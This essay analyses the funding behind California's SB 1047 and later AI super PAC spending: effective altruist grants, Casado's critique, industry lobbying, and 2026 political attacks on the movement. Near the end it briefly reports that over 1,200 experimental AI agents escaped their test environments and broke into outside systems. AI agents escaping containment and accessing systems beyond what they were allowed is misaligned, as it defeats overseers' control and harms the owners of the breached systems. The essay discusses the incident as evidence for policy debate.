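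The reply about audits is incomplete, because a law that makes developers test their models could bring business to a testing company even if another firm does the auditing. Giving up the stake is a better answer, because Hendrycks kept supporting SB 1047 after he no longer stood to gain from Gray Swan's sales, which suggests that profit was not his main reason. Ball noted that Hendrycks decided to give up the stake only after Pirate Wires had covered the story, and thought the episode showed how easily conflicts arise when one person combines research, lobbying and a startup. Ball's criticism of Hendrycks is fair, but it has little to do with the donors.

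### Supporters the money does not explain

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047's supporters included SEIU (one of the largest unions in the United States), the Latino Community Foundation, and the startups Notion and Imbue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also recorded support from labour organisations and "a host of tech companies". This support makes it hard to accept Ball's claim that almost every relevant party outside the effective altruist community had opposed the bill for months.

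The best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Casado never suggested that anyone had paid them. He dismissed them as Canadian academics who were not accountable to Californians, which challenges their standing but not their judgement of the risk. One of the donors, Tallinn, did give $4 million in 2024 to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, for a project called Safe AI for Humanity. But Bengio's concern came before that grant, since he and Hinton had both signed a CAIS statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Hinton had left his job at Google that same month so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which makes money an unlikely motive for him.

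Elon Musk did not need a grant, but CAIS could reach him through a personal connection. Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI on safety, and Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Musk had also worried about AI for years, and xAI would have had to obey the law along with its competitors.

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had its own reasons to back the bill. Alexander thought its letter to Newsom read as though the union was mainly worried about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. Ball observed that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk but backed the bill anyway. Tallinn gave $1.2 million in 2024 to an AI safety project at HitRecord, the company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom Alexander describes as a long-time effective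 altruist. The money might help explain why a few actors were so active, but the union already disliked AI and did not need much persuading.

Wiener and Calvin defended SB 1047 mostly on its content. Wiener told Fortune that it was a "light touch, basic safety bill". Calvin argued that it wrote into law what the big AI companies had already promised to do voluntarily, and he suspected that many opponents objected more to the precedent than to the bill itself. Their arguments respond to the charge that the bill was extreme, and the merit of those arguments doesn't depend on Tallinn's donations. In its grant descriptions, Open Philanthropy states that the purpose of CAIS's work is to reduce catastrophic and existential risks, and takes no position on any legislation.

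Casado had said that very few people were in favour of SB 1047, but supporters could also point to a poll in which Californians backed the bill by 62 per cent to 25. Supporters and opponents had agreed on the poll's wording, according to Alexander. Most respondents had probably given the bill little thought beforehand, so the result is better evidence that the idea was popular than that voters had asked for it.

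## Does it matter who pays, and who pays the other side?

Effective altruist donors did pay for much of the campaign Casado was fighting. Someone might conclude from this that the campaigners were wrong about AI, that legislators heard more from them than they would have without the money, or only that the campaigners should have disclosed who was paying them. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

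Grant records can't show that the campaigners were wrong, because a donor's money doesn't change what an AI model can do. Casado never said it did, and he based his case against SB 1047 on marginal risk. The demand for disclosure is reasonable, but disclosure would not have helped him much, since Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund both published their grants. His account of the money depends on the claim about volume, because he used the donors to explain how the bill got so far.

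### Can money make a disputed idea look settled?

Who pays can matter even if everyone is sincere. A state senator cannot test a language model, so he looks at how many credible people are worried and treats their agreement as evidence. This works if the experts made up their minds separately. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to endorse a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Five independent endorsements then multiply the odds that it is real by 2^5, or 32. Now suppose a donor went looking for five experts who already held this view, and could have found five whether or not the danger was real. Their endorsements should not change the odds, but they would look the same to the senator as independent ones.

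Open Philanthropy's giving looked somewhat like this. It funded RAND, CAIS, a research centre at Georgetown and fellows in Congress, so an official could hear the same concern from four places without realising they shared a funder. Some admirers of effective altruism also credit it with the attention AI risk now receives. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He meant this as praise and probably exaggerated, but Casado could have quoted him to support his criticism of the movement's influence.

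The argument misjudges what legislators would hear without the donors. They would hear mostly from the companies that would have to pay for safety rules, which is not a fair sample of opinion either. Those companies are few, rich and well aware of what the rules would cost them. A catastrophe would hurt almost everyone, but few people have enough at stake individually to hire a lobbyist. The size of the donors' grants does not show whether they are correcting an imbalance or creating one.

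A more useful question is whether people the donors did not pay reached the same view. Hinton did, and so did many voters. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Voters are not experts on AI, and years of funded advocacy may have influenced them. But the view is now common enough to be heard without the support of a few donors, however much it depended on them in 2024.

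### Casado's own interest

Casado applied a similar standard to himself at the Fortune conference in December 2024. In remarks quoted by Brice, he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had "a bias", and so he "should be a voice" but "should not drive the conversation". He added that he had been driving it in the fight over SB 1047, and he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on.

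He had been just as frank in August, when Sriram Krishnan asked why startups should care about SB 1047 if it applied only to models costing over $100 million. Casado began with what he called his biased view, saying that he personally worked with several private companies that would be doing training runs of that size. The bill could therefore have imposed duties and liability on those companies, which gave him a more definite financial interest than any he found among its supporters.

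In the same interview, he called the cause entirely personal and denied that the firm had told him to campaign or that he was paying others to do so. His history makes this believable. He recalled taking the same side about 25 years earlier, as an undergraduate, in disputes over cryptography and the internet. Like the donors, he held his belief before the money was involved. But an investment firm doesn't need to instruct a partner who already agrees with it, just as Open Philanthropy didn't need to instruct its fellows.

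Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, which is very hostile to Andreessen Horowitz, says the firm "masterminded" the campaign against SB 1047 and filled it with false claims. If so, the opposition was better organised than Casado's account of a personal cause suggests. But his denials covered only his own conduct, so they could be true even if his firm ran a campaign.

### Bootleggers on both sides

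Yandle's theory requires both sincere believers in a rule and people who profit from it. The big AI developers were the obvious candidates to profit from SB 1047, but most of them opposed it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came out in support after its feedback was taken into account. The bill was therefore not a scheme by large companies to drive out small ones, unless all three opponents misjudged their own interests.

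Casado responded to the point that the bill spared small companies by arguing that $100 million was not a high bar. He said a startup that had raised about $130 million and spent 80 per cent of it on chips would reach it. On this view, SB 1047 would have weighed most on well-funded challengers, which threaten the established developers more than tiny firms do. That is a good argument about where to set the threshold, but these challengers are also the kind of company venture capitalists invest in.

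The opposition had its own Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists were academics and programmers who feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The bootleggers were investors and companies that would avoid new costs and lawsuits. Some people belonged to both groups. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher whose opposition Casado often cited, had founded an AI company, World Labs. Casado also believed in the cause and had money at stake in it, a combination he found strange in people who feared AI and invested in it.

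Both coalitions therefore pass the test, so it can't settle which side was right. It is more useful for asking who would gain from particular clauses, such as Anthropic's proposed standard of care or the $100 million threshold.

### Comparing the sums

Philanthropists, lobbyists and political committees spend in such different ways that a single total for each side would be misleading. The table groups similar kinds of spending, though the dates do not always match.

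| Kind of money | AI safety side | Industry side |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Open Philanthropy: $97 million to the Georgetown centre, 2019–21; $16 million to RAND for general technology policy work, 2023; about $12.5 million to CAIS, 2022–23 | No public total |
| Lobbying | CAIS Action Fund: $501,237 on outside lobbyists, 2024 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft: nearly $69 million, 2022, on all issues |
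| Election spending, to late October 2026 | Public First network: about $24.4 million | Leading the Future: about $34.8 million |

The safety side has a clear lead only in grants, and much of that money went to broad research institutions. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a larger figure, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research focused on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment is mostly a technical problem, so comparing this figure with a campaign budget would badly overstate the donors' political spending. The lobbying comparison overstates the industry's spending on AI, because the industry figure also covers other issues.

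Election spending gives the best comparison, though nearly all of it came after Casado's interview. His firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, were already large political donors by then. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, in 2024 Andreessen gave $40 million to $50 million and Horowitz gave $40 million to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Tallinn's grants to the CAIS Action Fund in 2023 and 2024 came to about $3.2 million. Andreessen and Horowitz were not paying to fight SB 1047, but Casado's remark about a "pretty large funding apparatus" sounds odd coming from a partner in their firm.

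Leading the Future brought Fairshake's methods to AI in August 2025. Its founding backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale, and it has received more than $140 million. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, set up Public First to counter it. Their network includes super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which argues for stricter rules. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

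On paper, Leading the Future had much more money than Public First, but it did not dominate the campaign. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal election records to show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote a New York AI safety bill and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In that race, the most expensive AI contest of the year, Public First, which supports regulation, spent about $13.2 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent about $8.2 million to stop him. Public First also spent $3.5 million to help Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, in his race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress.

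It is hard to find out who paid for that. Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend Anthropic's money on elections, though a large gift for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigning. Public First Action is the same kind of nonprofit as the CAIS Action Fund and does not have to disclose its donors. One of the network's super PACs got most of its money from Public First Action, so the public record lists the nonprofit instead of the people who funded it. Casado's complaint about hidden influence fits this arrangement better than it fitted the 2024 grants.

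Leading the Future has its own opaque offshoot, a nonprofit called Build American AI. In June 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked it to fake social media accounts, including one that posed as a critic of AI and posted memes promoting violence. Whoever ran that account invented an opponent, which is worse than paying a real one to speak. Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

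Election money also influences policy differently from a grant. CAIS published its arguments, and Casado could answer them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men. Ads like these give voters no argument about AI to consider, but they show politicians that a vote on AI might bring spending for or against them. Alexander describes how Fairshake spent $10 million in 2024 on ads against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate and critic of cryptocurrency. The ads did not attack her views on cryptocurrency. Anyone who shares Casado's worry about laws with little evidence behind them should worry more about this kind of spending than about research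 grants.

Other critics made Casado's kind of argument about the industry. In June 2026 John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, criticised its political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, and argued that such sums drown out everyone else. The total includes Anthropic's money, so some of it supported stricter rules.

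The spending may not have achieved much. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to competitive general election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The donors behind SB 1047 may not have achieved much either, since the campaign they paid for ended in a veto.

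### The attack on effective altruism in 2026

Senior Trump administration figures took up the charge against effective altruism in mid-September 2026, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Their attacks followed a series of warnings about AI from inside the industry. The administration was also running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. Forlini quotes the Department of War's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

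For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump that was then circulating in the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. Casado, by contrast, had called the donors sincere and spent most of his time on the bill. The adviser treats the movement's other beliefs as reasons to dismiss its warnings about AI, but being wrong about animal welfare would not make those warnings wrong.

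The part of the memo about money and influence describes "the Anthropic knot", the personal ties between the company and the movement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Both Amodeis say they do not identify with the movement, but that does not remove the family or financial ties.

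The most detailed accusation came in late October from the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, was a sponsor of SB 1047 and has received money from Tallinn's fund.

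Wang shows that people with ties to effective altruism helped with the letter, but gives much weaker evidence of a plan. Wang notes that one of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Hedley joined Longview in 2024, after FTX had collapsed. Wang also points out that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure, had both received donations from Anthropic. Leading the Future spent $259,000 supporting Obernolte, so by the same reasoning he would be acting for both sides. A quick response to an accident may only mean that activists had prepared for one.

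The accident matters more than who publicised it. Agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems, which is much closer to the evidence of marginal risk that Casado asked for in 2024. The accident would be just as relevant if no effective altruist had mentioned it, and researchers can study what the agents did without knowing who funds Encode AI.

### When donors own shares in AI companies

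Some critics who want strict rules have the opposite complaint. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. AI Frontiers, the magazine that published it, also published a 2026 essay by Dan Hendrycks, whom Casado had presented in 2024 as part of effective altruism's network. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, and many effective altruists lean utilitarian.

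These critics worry about the movement's future income. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) predicts that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring effective altruism billions of dollars. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. eNCA quotes Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a different complaint from the left, that more and more of the money ends up with other effective altruists.

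Even a small share of $40 billion would greatly increase the budgets of AI safety groups, some of which check AI companies' work. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside organisations OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face. If such groups come to depend on AI fortunes, a fall in AI share prices could cut their funding, and a damaging report by one of them could contribute to that fall.

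Tallinn and Moskovitz had both invested in Anthropic before Casado spoke, and the stakes are now far larger. A donor with such an investment can be both a Baptist, who sincerely supports regulation, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. That is a more serious charge than the one Casado made, because a donor can't rebut it by being sincere.

Readers cannot tell from the shares which rules a donor will favour, though. Someone who wanted Anthropic to prosper might favour rules that it could meet more cheaply than its rivals, as Casado feared. The same person would have reason to oppose a ban on building superintelligence, which is closer to what Williams feared. They might support or oppose a temporary slowdown, since it would delay Anthropic's products but might also protect its lead. Readers can judge a donor's motives better by checking which rules the donor's groups support, and whether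 they ever back one that would cost Anthropic more than its competitors. They can only do this if donors disclose what they own, as Casado did in general terms when he admitted his bias.
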